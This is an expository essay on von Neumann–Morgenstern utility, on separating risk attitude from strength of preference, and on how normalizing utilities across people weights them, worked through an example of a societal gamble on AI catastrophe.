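# Risk attitude and welfare weight in von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with application to gambles on AI catastrophe

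## What does an expected-utility function tell us about a person?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account in economics and decision theory of how a consistent person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome has a number, called its utility, and the person ranks risky options by their average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the modern form of the theory in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, so these numbers are usually called vNM utilities.

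Economists and philosophers also add vNM utilities across people to judge which policy would be best for a group. But these utilities come from choices among gambles, so they partly reflect each person's attitude to risk. Adding them therefore lets that attitude affect how much the person's gains and losses count. The effect matters most when a whole population faces a single gamble, as it may with advanced AI if the technology could bring either great prosperity or catastrophe.

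### Lotteries and axioms

The theory starts from a person's preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. The outcomes can be sums of money, but in an open textbook on game theory, the economist Giacomo Bonanno (2015) also mentions a person's state of health and rain on the day of an outdoor party. A sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1.

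Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that these preferences are consistent in certain ways. The most common modern version of their theory has four such assumptions, or axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
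- Independence: if the person prefers one lottery to another, and we mix both in the same proportion with the same third lottery, the preference stays as it was.

The usual defence of transitivity is that a person with intransitive preferences would pay to end up where they started, swapping A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A. The rationale for independence is that the part two mixtures share is the same whichever one the person picks, so it should not affect the choice.

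Continuity is the axiom that matters most for catastrophes, because it rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a better result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that many people who think they would never stake their life for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of death. Someone who would refuse every gamble with any chance of catastrophe, while still thinking the prize would be an improvement, has no vNM utility function.

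Real people do not always satisfy the axioms. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked people with good training in probability to compare two pairs of lotteries. The first pair offered either $1 million for certain or an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most preferred the certain million. The second pair offered either a 90% chance of $1 million or an 89% chance of $5 million, and most preferred the chance of $5 million. No set of vNM utilities fits both answers. If $0 has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, the first answer implies that the utility of $1 million is above 89/90, and the second implies that it is below 89/90. Bonanno takes this as a reason to read the theory as an account of how rational people should choose, not of how people do choose. A utility function fitted to somebody's actual answers is therefore an idealisation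 of that person.

What the axioms buy is a representation theorem. A person's preferences satisfy them exactly when there is a function u, with a number u(o) for every outcome o, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery with outcomes o₁, o₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected utility is

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The proof also shows where the utility numbers come from. By continuity, the person is indifferent between each outcome and some lottery over the best and worst outcomes. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, the person remains indifferent when we replace each outcome in a more complicated lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery. After all the replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the overall chance of the best one is the sum above. Between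 two such lotteries, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

On this scale, the utility of an outcome is the probability p at which the person finds that outcome exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The person doesn't need to have this number in mind. Bonanno remarks that it would make no sense to ask people what their vNM utility function is. The function is a tool for representing their ranking, and we build it by asking them about choices they can understand.

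### What the numbers fix and what they leave open

Suppose a person ranks three holidays: Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show how a lottery can determine where the middle option falls between the other two. We offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

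We chose the 0 and the 1 arbitrarily. If we had put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one, and the ranking of lotteries is the same. In general, if u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Mathematicians call such a change of scale a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a familiar example.

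Every such change preserves the ratio between two differences in utility, because subtracting cancels the constant b and dividing cancels a. On either scale, the difference in utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three quarters of the difference between Amsterdam and Cardiff (0.75 out of 1, or 3 out of 4). Neither a single utility level nor the absolute size of a difference has meaning by itself.

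So the unit does not carry over from one person to another. Two people might rank the three holidays in the same way and both be indifferent at 3/4. Their utility functions on the 0 to 1 scale would then be identical, even if the options ranged from terrible to wonderful for one person and only from quite bad to bad for the other. We could not tell these two people apart by their choices among lotteries, even if we observed every choice they could make. To conclude that the trip to Cardiff would do as much for the second person as for the first, we would need further evidence or a further assumption.

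### Attitudes to risk

When outcomes are amounts of money, or of anything else that comes in quantities, the utility function also has a shape, and economists infer a person's attitude to risk from that shape. Someone who prefers a sure $4,000 to a 70% chance of $6,000 turns down a lottery that pays $4,200 on average. For this person, the lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount they find exactly as good as the lottery, is below $4,000. A person is risk-averse if the certainty equivalent is below the average payout, risk-neutral if the two are equal, and risk-loving if it is above. The risk premium is the average payout minus the certainty equivalent, or the amount the person would give up, on average, to avoid the risk.

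A person who is risk-averse in this sense has a concave utility function, one that rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. Suppose a person's utility for x dollars is the square root of x, and they are offered a coin flip for $100 or nothing. The expected utility is half of 10, which is 5, the utility of a sure $25. This person would trade the coin flip, which has an average payout of $50, for any sure sum above $25. For a risk-neutral person, utility rises in a straight line with money, and the certainty equivalent of the same coin flip is $50.

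John Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, and the economist Kenneth Arrow turned this into a measurement. As Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, give it, Pratt's measure of risk aversion at wealth w is

r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w)

where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For a small gamble that is fair on average, the risk premium is roughly half of r times the variance of the gamble. In the square-root case r(w) is 1/(2w). At a wealth of $100 it equals 0.005, so the person would pay about 25 cents to avoid a coin flip for ten dollars up or down.

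Dividing by the slope makes the Arrow–Pratt measure independent of the scale chosen for utility. Multiplying a utility function by a multiplies both u″ and u′ by a, so their ratio doesn't change, and adding a constant affects neither. We can therefore compare the measure across people, even though we cannot compare their utilities this way. According to *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn 1988), one person has a higher r than another at every level of wealth exactly when the first person's risk premium is larger for every lottery, and exactly when the first person's utility function is a concave transformation of the second's, that is, the second's function bent further downwards.

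### A gamble on AI

The same tools apply to outcomes other than money, such as a catastrophe from AI, the status quo, and a very good future that advanced AI makes possible. An enthusiast and a skeptic both rank the good future first and the catastrophe last. They agree about all the probabilities, so any difference between them is in what they want.

We can place the status quo between the other two outcomes by using the standard gamble, a method from health economics. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016) outlines its usual form. An interviewer asks a person to choose between living in some state of ill health for a number of years and a gamble that leads either to full health for those years or to immediate death. The interviewer changes the probability of death until the person is indifferent. In the AI case, the sure option is the status quo, and the gamble leads to catastrophe with probability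 p and to the good future otherwise.

The enthusiast accepts this gamble as long as p is no higher than 50%. The skeptic accepts it only up to 10%. These figures are their risk thresholds. With the catastrophe at 0 and the good future at 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 1 − p, and at the threshold this must equal the utility of the status quo. So the status quo has a utility of 0.5 for the enthusiast and 0.9 for the skeptic. On any other scale the threshold is

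p* = [u(good future) − u(status quo)] / [u(good future) − u(catastrophe)]

which is again a ratio of differences, and so it does not depend on where we put the zero or how large we make the unit.

These three outcomes are not amounts of anything, so we can't yet call either person's utility function concave. Suppose that on some measure, such as average consumption, the status quo lies halfway between the catastrophe and the good future. If we plot utility against that measure, the enthusiast's three points lie on a straight line, so the enthusiast is risk-neutral in that measure. The skeptic's middle point lies far above the line between the other two, so the skeptic is strongly risk-averse in that measure and much prefers the status quo for certain to an even chance of the catastrophe or the good future.

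### Adding two people together

At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the enthusiast would take the gamble and the skeptic would not. To decide whether a society made up of these two people should take it, a utilitarian adds up their utilities for each option and chooses the option with the higher sum. This method assumes that a one-unit gain to one person exactly makes up for a one-unit loss to the other.

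On the 0 to 1 scales, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 for both people. The enthusiast gains 0.3 over the status quo and the skeptic loses 0.1, so the gamble has the higher total. But utilities five times as large represent the skeptic's preferences equally well, with the catastrophe at 0, the status quo at 4.5 and the good future at 5. The skeptic's threshold is still 10%, and all the skeptic's choices stay the same. The skeptic now loses 0.5, however, so the status quo has the higher total. Shifting a person's zero would not change the comparison, since it adds the same amount to both options. The result depends on the unit, and the two people's preferences do not determine a common one. Adding their utilities therefore requires a normalization, a rule that fixes the scale of each person's utilities.

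Even with a rule in hand, it is unclear what the skeptic's 0.9 represents. The skeptic may think that life is already good and that the very good future would add little. Avoiding catastrophe is then worth nine times as much as moving from the status quo to the good future, and a person who simply weighed those two amounts by their probabilities would accept at most a 10% chance of catastrophe. Alternatively, the skeptic may expect to gain as much from the good future as they would lose in a catastrophe, but dislike gambling with what people now have. The 0.9 could also reflect a mixture of the two.

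The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Bangkok's 0.75 as a position on a scale of desirability, which would favour the first reading of the skeptic. But this assumes that people value a lottery at the average desirability of its prizes, and whether the skeptic does so is the point in question. Fishburn stresses that the vNM axioms concern only which lottery a person prefers, not how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another. The two kinds of skeptic would give the same answer to every standard gamble.

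## How do risk attitude and strength of preference end up in one function?

The two readings of the skeptic come from two meanings of the word "utility". Economists had long used it for the satisfaction people get from what they have. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later used it for numbers that describe choices among gambles.

### Bernoulli's utility

Early writers on probability valued a gamble at its average payout. Daniel Bernoulli objected to this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), a translation of his 1738 Latin paper. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, an average of 10,000. Bernoulli thought the man could reasonably sell the ticket for 9,000, while a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He concluded that the ticket's value depends on the utility of the money to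 its owner, and that 1,000 ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man.

Bernoulli then proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. His argument for this involves no gambles. He compared a man who has 100,000 ducats with a man who has the same number of half-ducats. If a half-ducat means as much to the poorer man as a ducat to the richer one, a gain of one ducat brings the poorer man twice as much utility. Utility in this sense measures welfare, or how well off a person is.

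Bernoulli valued gambles by a further rule, which kept the old practice of averaging but averaged utilities instead of ducats. Suppose two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair game. Each then has an even chance of ending with 50 or 150 ducats, which on the logarithmic curve is worth the same as having √(50 × 150), or about 87, ducats for certain. By agreeing to play, each player loses the equivalent of about 13 ducats. A player who started with 200 ducats and staked the same 50 would lose only about six.

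Bernoulli's players avoid fair bets only because losing 50 ducats would lower their welfare more than winning 50 would raise it. A gamble is exactly as good for them as a sure level of welfare equal to the gamble's average welfare. The economist Franz Dietrich calls this attitude intrinsic risk neutrality in *Welfare vs. Utility* (*Economic Theory*, 2026). It is a substantial assumption, because someone could agree with everything Bernoulli wrote about paupers and rich men and still refuse an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of welfare. The philosopher John Broome gave the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" to the closely related claim that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher.

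### The utility of von Neumann and Morgenstern

In the later nineteenth century, economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall built Bernoulli's idea that extra wealth matters less and less into their theory of consumers, but left out gambles. As Fishburn recounts, a later generation including Vilfredo Pareto insisted that utility represented only a person's ranking of options, so that differences in utility had no meaning. A few economists of the 1920s and 1930s disagreed, pointing out that people compare the strength of their preferences all the time, and wrote down axioms for such comparisons.

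Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility therefore seemed to settle an old dispute, because it made ratios of utility differences meaningful again. But the theory derived those ratios from rankings of lotteries alone, without any judgments about strength of preference.

Fishburn shows the difference with two ways of finding the amount of money halfway between $0 and $100 in utility. Bernoulli's midpoint is the amount at which moving up from $0 matters to the person as much as moving on to $100, which might be $40. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's midpoint is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as a coin flip between $0 and $100. The axioms don't require this to be $40 too. A person who dislikes uncertainty for its own sake might find a sure $30 exactly as good as the coin flip, and then $30 is the midpoint of their vNM utility while $40 is still the midpoint of their strength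 of preference.

Daniel Ellsberg explained in a 1954 article in the *Economic Journal* why the two were easy to confuse. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and must choose between B for certain and a lottery over A and C. An economist of the old school and a follower of von Neumann and Morgenstern would both give the three outcomes numbers, multiply by the probabilities, and predict that the person will pick the option with the higher total. The old-school economist would get the numbers by asking how much more the person likes one outcome than another, and could make the prediction without having seen the person gamble. The follower of von Neumann and Morgenstern would have to infer them from the person's choices among other lotteries.

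According to Fishburn, economists took about a decade to understand this correctly, helped by explanations from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, among others. He adds that several writers wished von Neumann and Morgenstern had chosen a word other than "utility".

### Two reasons to turn down a gamble

Raiffa later worked with David Bell on how much the two measures differ for a given person. Their paper *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988) opens with a decision maker who is indifferent between a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $5,000 or nothing. The gamble pays $2,500 on average, so the risk premium is $1,000. Bell and Raiffa suggest two concerns that could explain the premium, and ask how much of it is due to each. The person may feel that the first $2,500 would do much more for them than the second, which is a matter of strength of preference. The person may also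 be nervous about the uncertainty in the gamble, which Bell and Raiffa call intrinsic risk aversion.

If we could also measure strength of preference, we could answer them. Suppose the person tells us that going from $0 to $2,000 matters exactly as much as going from $2,000 to $5,000. Someone who felt this way and had no dislike of uncertainty would value the gamble at $2,000. So $500 of the premium would come from the declining value of money, and the other $500 from intrinsic risk aversion.

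Bell and Raiffa had practical reasons to care about intrinsic risk aversion. Consultants often work out a client's utility function by asking about gambles, but many clients find these questions uncomfortable. Other consultants ask only about strength of preference and then use the answers to advise on risky decisions. If intrinsic risk aversion is real, they may recommend gambles that the client has good reason to refuse. *Relative Risk Aversion* (*Management Science*, 1982) had already criticized the conventional measures of risk attitude for confounding strength of preference with intrinsic risk aversion, including the Arrow–Pratt measure, which depends only on the curvature of vNM utility.

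### One curve, many explanations

Dietrich illustrates the problem with four explanations of a single concave utility curve. We can apply them to the person from earlier, whose utility for x dollars is √x and who would accept a sure $25 in place of a coin flip between $100 and nothing.

- Each extra dollar adds the same welfare, and the person is averse to risk in welfare.
- Each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before, and the person is neutral to risk in welfare, like Bernoulli's players.
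- Extra dollars add slightly less and less welfare, and the person is slightly averse to risk in welfare.
- Each extra dollar adds more welfare than the one before, but the person is so averse to risk in welfare that they still turn down fair bets.

The last one sounds odd for money in general, but Bernoulli described a case where it could apply. A rich prisoner has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The second 2,000 may well be worth more to him than the first.

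To see how welfare and risk attitude combine, write W(x) for the person's welfare at outcome x and U(x) for their vNM utility. We suppose that when nothing is uncertain the person prefers more welfare to less. Utility then rises whenever welfare does, so there is an increasing function φ that turns one into the other:

U(x) = φ(W(x))

All of the person's intrinsic risk attitude is in the shape of φ. If φ is a straight line, the person cares only about expected welfare. If it bends downwards, the person is averse to risk in welfare, and if it bends upwards, they like it. Differentiating twice with respect to the outcome gives

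U′ = φ′(W) · W′

U″ = φ″(W) · (W′)² + φ′(W) · W″

and dividing the second line by the first gives Dietrich's decomposition:

U″/U′ = W″/W′ + W′ρ, where ρ = φ″(W)/φ′(W)

The left side, U″/U′, is the Arrow–Pratt measure without its minus sign. Dietrich omits the sign throughout, so negative values mean risk aversion and positive values mean risk seeking. ρ is the same kind of measure, but taken with respect to welfare instead of money.

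The term W″/W′ is the proportional rate at which marginal welfare changes as the outcome improves. If it equals −0.01, each extra dollar adds about 1% less welfare than the one before. In the term W′ρ, the intrinsic risk attitude ρ is measured per unit of welfare, and multiplying it by W′, the welfare an extra dollar adds, converts it to a risk attitude per dollar. A billionaire who hates risk in welfare may still be relaxed about a $10,000 bet, because so little welfare depends on it.

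For the square-root curve, U″/U′ at $100 is −0.005. This is how the four explanations split it up, with a particular welfare function for each:

| Welfare from x dollars | From welfare, W″/W′ | From intrinsic risk attitude, W′ρ | Total, U″/U′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| √x | −0.005 | 0 | −0.005 |
| x^0.75 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 | −0.005 |
| x² | +0.01 | −0.015 | −0.005 |

We could add as many rows as we liked, because for any welfare function that rises with money, some φ turns it into √x. The person's choices among gambles determine √x but not how it divides into a welfare function and φ.

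Some theorists avoid the problem by representing attitudes to risk outside the utility function. In the approach that Dietrich associates with Peter Wakker, people weight probabilities, for instance by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the utility curve reflects only welfare. But anyone who weights probabilities this way violates the independence axiom and so has no vNM utility function to decompose. If a person satisfies the axioms, the theory can represent their dislike of risk in welfare only through the utility curve.

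### A constant attitude to risk in welfare

The decomposition holds whether or not a person's intrinsic risk attitude changes with their level of welfare. To get a formula we can put numbers into, we need to say more about φ. Dietrich proposes that the attitude is constant, meaning that if we raise every possible level of welfare in a gamble by the same amount, the certain level that is as good as the gamble rises by that amount too. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4 for certain.

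Under this condition ρ is a single number. The slope of φ then changes at a constant proportional rate, so it is an exponential function of welfare. If we put the zero of utility at zero welfare and give φ a slope of 1 there, we get

U = (e^(ρW) − 1)/ρ

As ρ approaches 0, this becomes U = W, which is Bernoulli's case. In the example with 1.4, ρ is about −0.8.

Economists often make a similar assumption about money, which Dietrich argues is much less plausible. Suppose an even chance of owning $0 or $10,000 is as good to you as owning $2,000 for certain. If your attitude to risk in money were constant, an even chance of owning $100,000 or $110,000 would be only as good as owning $102,000 for certain. Most people would want more than $102,000 in place of that gamble, because at that level of wealth the $10,000 makes little difference to how well off they are. The decomposition accounts for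 this without any change in ρ, because W′ shrinks as people get richer, so the same bet carries less risk in welfare.

This is a good argument against the assumption about money, but it doesn't establish the one about welfare. Some people may become more risk-averse as their lives get worse, or more reckless when they have little left to lose, and no single ρ is right for them. We will use a constant ρ for the AI gamble because it is simple and the main difficulty doesn't depend on it.

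### Two skeptics with the same threshold

Suppose that the enthusiast and the skeptic would each have a welfare of −50 after a catastrophe, 0 under the status quo, and +50 in the very good future. We assume that both care only about their own welfare. Real people may refuse an AI gamble for their grandchildren's sake, and their choices would then be evidence of their preferences but not direct evidence of their welfare.

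The enthusiast is neutral to risk in welfare, so U = W. The threshold is then 50/100, the 50% we started with.

The skeptic has the same welfare in each outcome but is averse to risk in it. To avoid working with a negative number, we can write r for −ρ, and the formula becomes

U = (1 − e^(−rW))/r

With r = (ln 9)/50, or about 0.044, the utility of the good future is 20.2 and the utility of the catastrophe is −182.0, while the status quo stays at 0. When the possible gain and loss in welfare are both 50, the loss in utility is e^(50r) times the gain, so this value of r makes the loss nine times the gain. The threshold is now 20.2/202.3, or 10%.

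This skeptic is extremely cautious. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, the gamble has an average welfare of 40, but the skeptic finds it no better than a guaranteed welfare of 0. The skeptic would also rather have a guaranteed welfare of about −34 than an even chance of the catastrophe or the good future, even though −34 is more than two thirds of the way down from the status quo to the catastrophe.

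The skeptic would also have this threshold if they were as neutral to risk in welfare as the enthusiast but expected little from the good future. Suppose the catastrophe is still −50 and the status quo 0, but the good future is only 50/9, or about 5.6. Since U = W, the threshold is 5.6/55.6, or 10%.

We can also combine the two. If r is half as large as before, a good future with a welfare of about 11.4 gives a threshold of 10%. If r is slightly larger than before, at 0.045, the same threshold requires a good future with a welfare of about 64, which is more than the skeptic would lose in a catastrophe. These two cases correspond to Dietrich's third and fourth explanations.

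We cannot tell which story is true from choices among gambles on these three outcomes, because the status quo has a utility of 0.9 in every story.

Improving the good future further would let us tell the two skeptics apart only if we knew how much welfare the improvement added. If the welfare gain from the good future doubled, the risk-neutral skeptic would accept up to an 18% chance of catastrophe. The risk-averse skeptic would accept only up to 11%, and never much more than that however good the future became, because utility levels off as welfare rises. But we can't learn from their choices among gambles whether the welfare gain has doubled. For that we would need another source, such as the skeptic's own comparisons of one sure improvement with another, or further assumptions about welfare like those Dietrich goes on to make.

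How the gamble would affect the skeptic's welfare depends greatly on which story is true. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, both versions of the skeptic refuse it. The gamble would lower the risk-neutral skeptic's expected welfare by about 5.6, since 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 5.6 is about −5.6. It would raise the risk-averse skeptic's expected welfare by 30, the same amount as the enthusiast's.

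## How does the choice of scale turn risk attitude into weight?

Suppose the enthusiast and the skeptic decide about the AI gamble together by adding their vNM utilities. We use the skeptic who is averse to risk in welfare, so both people have a welfare of −50 after a catastrophe, 0 under the status quo and +50 in the good future. The normalization determines where the pair's threshold lies between the skeptic's 10% and the enthusiast's 50%.

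### A weighted average of thresholds

On any given scale, let wᵢ be the distance between person i's utility in the catastrophe and in the good future:

wᵢ = uᵢ(good future) − uᵢ(catastrophe)

Write pᵢ for the person's own threshold. A threshold is the share of this distance that lies above the status quo, so the good future is better than the status quo by wᵢpᵢ. A gamble with a chance p of catastrophe is worse than the good future for certain by wᵢp. The gamble's advantage over the status quo is therefore

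wᵢpᵢ − wᵢp = wᵢ(pᵢ − p)

which is positive when p is below the person's threshold and negative when it is above. Society accepts the gamble as long as these advantages add up to zero or more. Setting the sum to zero and solving for p gives society's threshold:

p* = Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ

This is an average of the individual thresholds, weighted by wᵢ. A person's choices among gambles determine pᵢ but not the implicit weight wᵢ, which therefore comes entirely from the normalization.

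If the skeptic gets k times the enthusiast's weight, the pair's threshold is (0.5 + 0.1k)/(1 + k). With equal weights it is 30%, and with k = 3 it is 20%. By choosing k we can get any threshold between 10% and 50%. If the two people had the same threshold, the weights would make no difference.

### Five scales

We could set everyone's gain from the good future equal to 1. The gain is wᵢpᵢ, so wᵢ is 1/pᵢ, which is 2 for the enthusiast and 10 for the skeptic. In a catastrophe the enthusiast would lose 1 and the skeptic 9. The skeptic's weight is five times the enthusiast's, and the pair's threshold is (2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1)/12, or 16.7%.

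We could instead set everyone's loss from the catastrophe equal to 1. Then wᵢ is 1/(1 − pᵢ), which is still 2 for the enthusiast but only 1.11 for the skeptic, whose possible gain is now only 1/9. The enthusiast now has 1.8 times the skeptic's weight, and the threshold is 35.7%.

Both scales reflect a real equality between these two people, since the good future would add 50 to each person's welfare and the catastrophe would take 50 away. But the skeptic's utility function makes the loss nine times as large as the gain, while the enthusiast's makes them equal. We can therefore match the two people on gains or on losses, but not on both. If we match them on gains, together they accept less than half as much risk as if we match them on losses.

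Relative utilitarianism scales utilities so that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, describe the rule as first putting everyone's vNM utilities between 0 and 1 and then adding them. The idea is much older than the name. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, report that Kenneth Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. Both weights are 1 on this scale, and the threshold is 30%.

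Fleurbaey and Zuber propose dividing each person's utility by its slope at a poverty line, so that a little extra consumption at that point counts the same for everyone. We can similarly match slopes at the status quo, where welfare is zero. The skeptic's function, U = (1 − e^(−rW))/r, and the enthusiast's, U = W, both already have a slope of 1 there. The distance in utility from catastrophe to good future is 202.3 for the skeptic and 100 for the enthusiast, so the skeptic gets about twice the weight, and the threshold is 23.2%.

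To use this scale, we have to know how much welfare each outcome brings. If the skeptic were risk-neutral in welfare and expected only 5.6 from the good future, the skeptic's distance would be 55.6 and the pair's threshold 35.7%. The other scales give the same result for both kinds of skeptic because they use only vNM utilities, which are identical for the two.

The last of the five scales gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how far numbers spread around their average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the enthusiast's utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.408. The skeptic's are 0, 0.9 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.450. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives the enthusiast a weight of 2.45 and the skeptic a weight of 2.22, which puts the threshold at 31.0%.

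The table lists the five results, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of person i's 0 to 1 utilities. In each row, only the ratio of the two weights matters.

| What the scale makes equal | wᵢ | Enthusiast's weight | Skeptic's weight | Society's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from status quo to good future | 1/pᵢ | 2 | 10 | 16.7% |
| Marginal utility of welfare at the status quo | Uᵢ(good future) − Uᵢ(catastrophe), with slope 1 at the status quo | 100 | 202.3 | 23.2% |
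| Range from catastrophe to good future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30.0% |
| Variance over the three outcomes | 1/σᵢ | 2.45 | 2.22 | 31.0% |
| Loss from status quo to catastrophe | 1/(1 − pᵢ) | 2 | 1.11 | 35.7% |

At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the pair would refuse the gamble on the equal-gain scale and accept it on the other four. At 25%, they would also refuse it on the scale with equal marginal utility.

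### What equal weights leave unequal

The 0 to 1 scale looks neutral because it gives everyone a weight of 1. As Börgers and Choo (2017) explain in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, this equality means that a planner is indifferent to moving one percentage point of probability from one person's worst outcome to that person's best outcome if one percentage point also moves from another person's best outcome to their worst. This holds for any two people.

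This treats chances of the best outcome equally, but not changes in welfare. Moving from the status quo to the good future adds 50 to each person's welfare, but it counts as 0.5 for the enthusiast and 0.1 for the skeptic. Moving from the status quo to the catastrophe subtracts 50 from each person's welfare, but it counts as 0.5 for the enthusiast and 0.9 for the skeptic.

Because of these differences, the skeptic's dislike of gambles decides who gets a benefit even when the choice involves no risk. If the planner could give the good future to only one of the two people and leave the other with the status quo, the planner would choose the enthusiast. The planner would even prefer a 21% chance of giving it to the enthusiast to giving it to the skeptic with certainty. If the planner could spare only one of them a catastrophe, the planner would spare the skeptic.

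Multiplying the skeptic's utilities by a constant cannot correct this, because the two curves have different shapes. We would have to multiply by 5 to make the gains equal and by 5/9 to make the losses equal. The enthusiast's utility rises at a constant rate, while an extra unit of welfare adds 81 times as much to the skeptic's utility just above the catastrophe as just below the good future. Multiplying by a constant changes the slope by the same factor everywhere, so the skeptic's slope still varies 81-fold.

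A multiplier only moves the point at which a small gain in welfare counts equally for both people. This point is at a welfare of about −16 on the 0 to 1 scale, about +21 on the equal-gain scale and about −29 on the equal-loss scale. Below it the skeptic's gains count for more, and above it the enthusiast's do. If we set the point at the good future, the skeptic would weigh 18 times as much as the enthusiast and the threshold would be 12%. If we set it at the catastrophe, the enthusiast would weigh more than four times as much as the skeptic and the threshold would be 43%.

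Fleurbaey and Zuber object to the 0 to 1 scale partly because the position of this point depends on the exact shapes of the two curves. With the same consumption, the more risk-averse person may therefore have priority for extra resources in one pair of people and not in another. Fleurbaey and Zuber's own scale fixes the point at the poverty line for everyone. Below the line the more risk-averse person always has priority, and above it the less risk-averse person does. They also note that no normalization gives people with different risk attitudes the same expected utility whenever they face the same risk.

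To count equal changes in welfare equally at every level, we would have to straighten the skeptic's curve. The straightened function would no longer represent how the skeptic ranks gambles, so it would not be the skeptic's vNM utility function.

### Outcomes that are not on offer

So far we have assumed only three outcomes. The 0 to 1 scale depends on which outcomes we include, because the best and worst of them fix its ends. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) use an example from Pearce to show why we might want to include outcomes that nobody can choose.

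A kindergarten has five children, and the fifth has a fatal illness. Under option x, the first four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If x and y are the only outcomes on the scale, each of the first four children has a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y, and the fifth has the reverse. Option x therefore has a total utility of 4, and option y has 1. Now we add four unavailable outcomes to the scale. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the others get their 1,001 toys. Death is now at 0 for every child and the extra toy is a tiny step near the top of the scale, so option y has a much higher total than option x.

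Dhillon and Mertens quote a related remark of Arrow's that we can say one person prefers A to B more strongly than another prefers B to A only if we also know how each compares A and B with other alternatives. As a result, preferences about unavailable outcomes can change the decision, which violates Arrow's own condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

We can see the effect in the AI gamble. Suppose someone describes an even better future, with a welfare of +150 for both people, which nothing on offer could bring about. The two people's preferences among the original outcomes stay the same, and so do their thresholds. But the enthusiast's range doubles from 100 to 200, so the distance from the catastrophe to the good future shrinks from 1 to 0.5. The skeptic's utility has nearly levelled off by then. It rises only from 20.2 in the good future to 22.7 in the better one, and the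 skeptic's distance shrinks from 1 to 0.99. The pair's threshold is now

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.99)

or about 23%, down from 30%. If we described better and better futures, the enthusiast's weight would approach zero and the threshold would approach 10%. And if there is no upper limit to welfare, the enthusiast has no best outcome at all and we cannot construct the scale. Fleurbaey and Zuber raise this problem for consumption, which has no natural maximum.

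Adding a terrible outcome has the opposite effect. If we include a catastrophe with a welfare of −150 instead of the better future, the enthusiast's weight is again 0.5. The skeptic's weight drops to about 0.012, because the new outcome is so far down the skeptic's curve that the drop to it takes up nearly the whole scale. The threshold rises to 49%. So on this scale, people who are averse to risk in welfare lose influence when we include worse catastrophes, even ones that cannot happen.

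We could avoid imaginary outcomes by scaling utilities over only the available options. Peitler and Schlag derive a rule of this kind from one set of axioms, and a rule that uses all possible outcomes from another set. Suppose the only options are the status quo and the gamble with a given chance of catastrophe, p. Everyone who prefers the gamble then has a utility of 1 for it and 0 for the status quo, and everyone else has the reverse. Adding these utilities amounts to taking a majority vote, so how far p is from anyone's threshold makes no difference. With one enthusiast and one skeptic, the vote is tied whenever p is between 10% and 50%.

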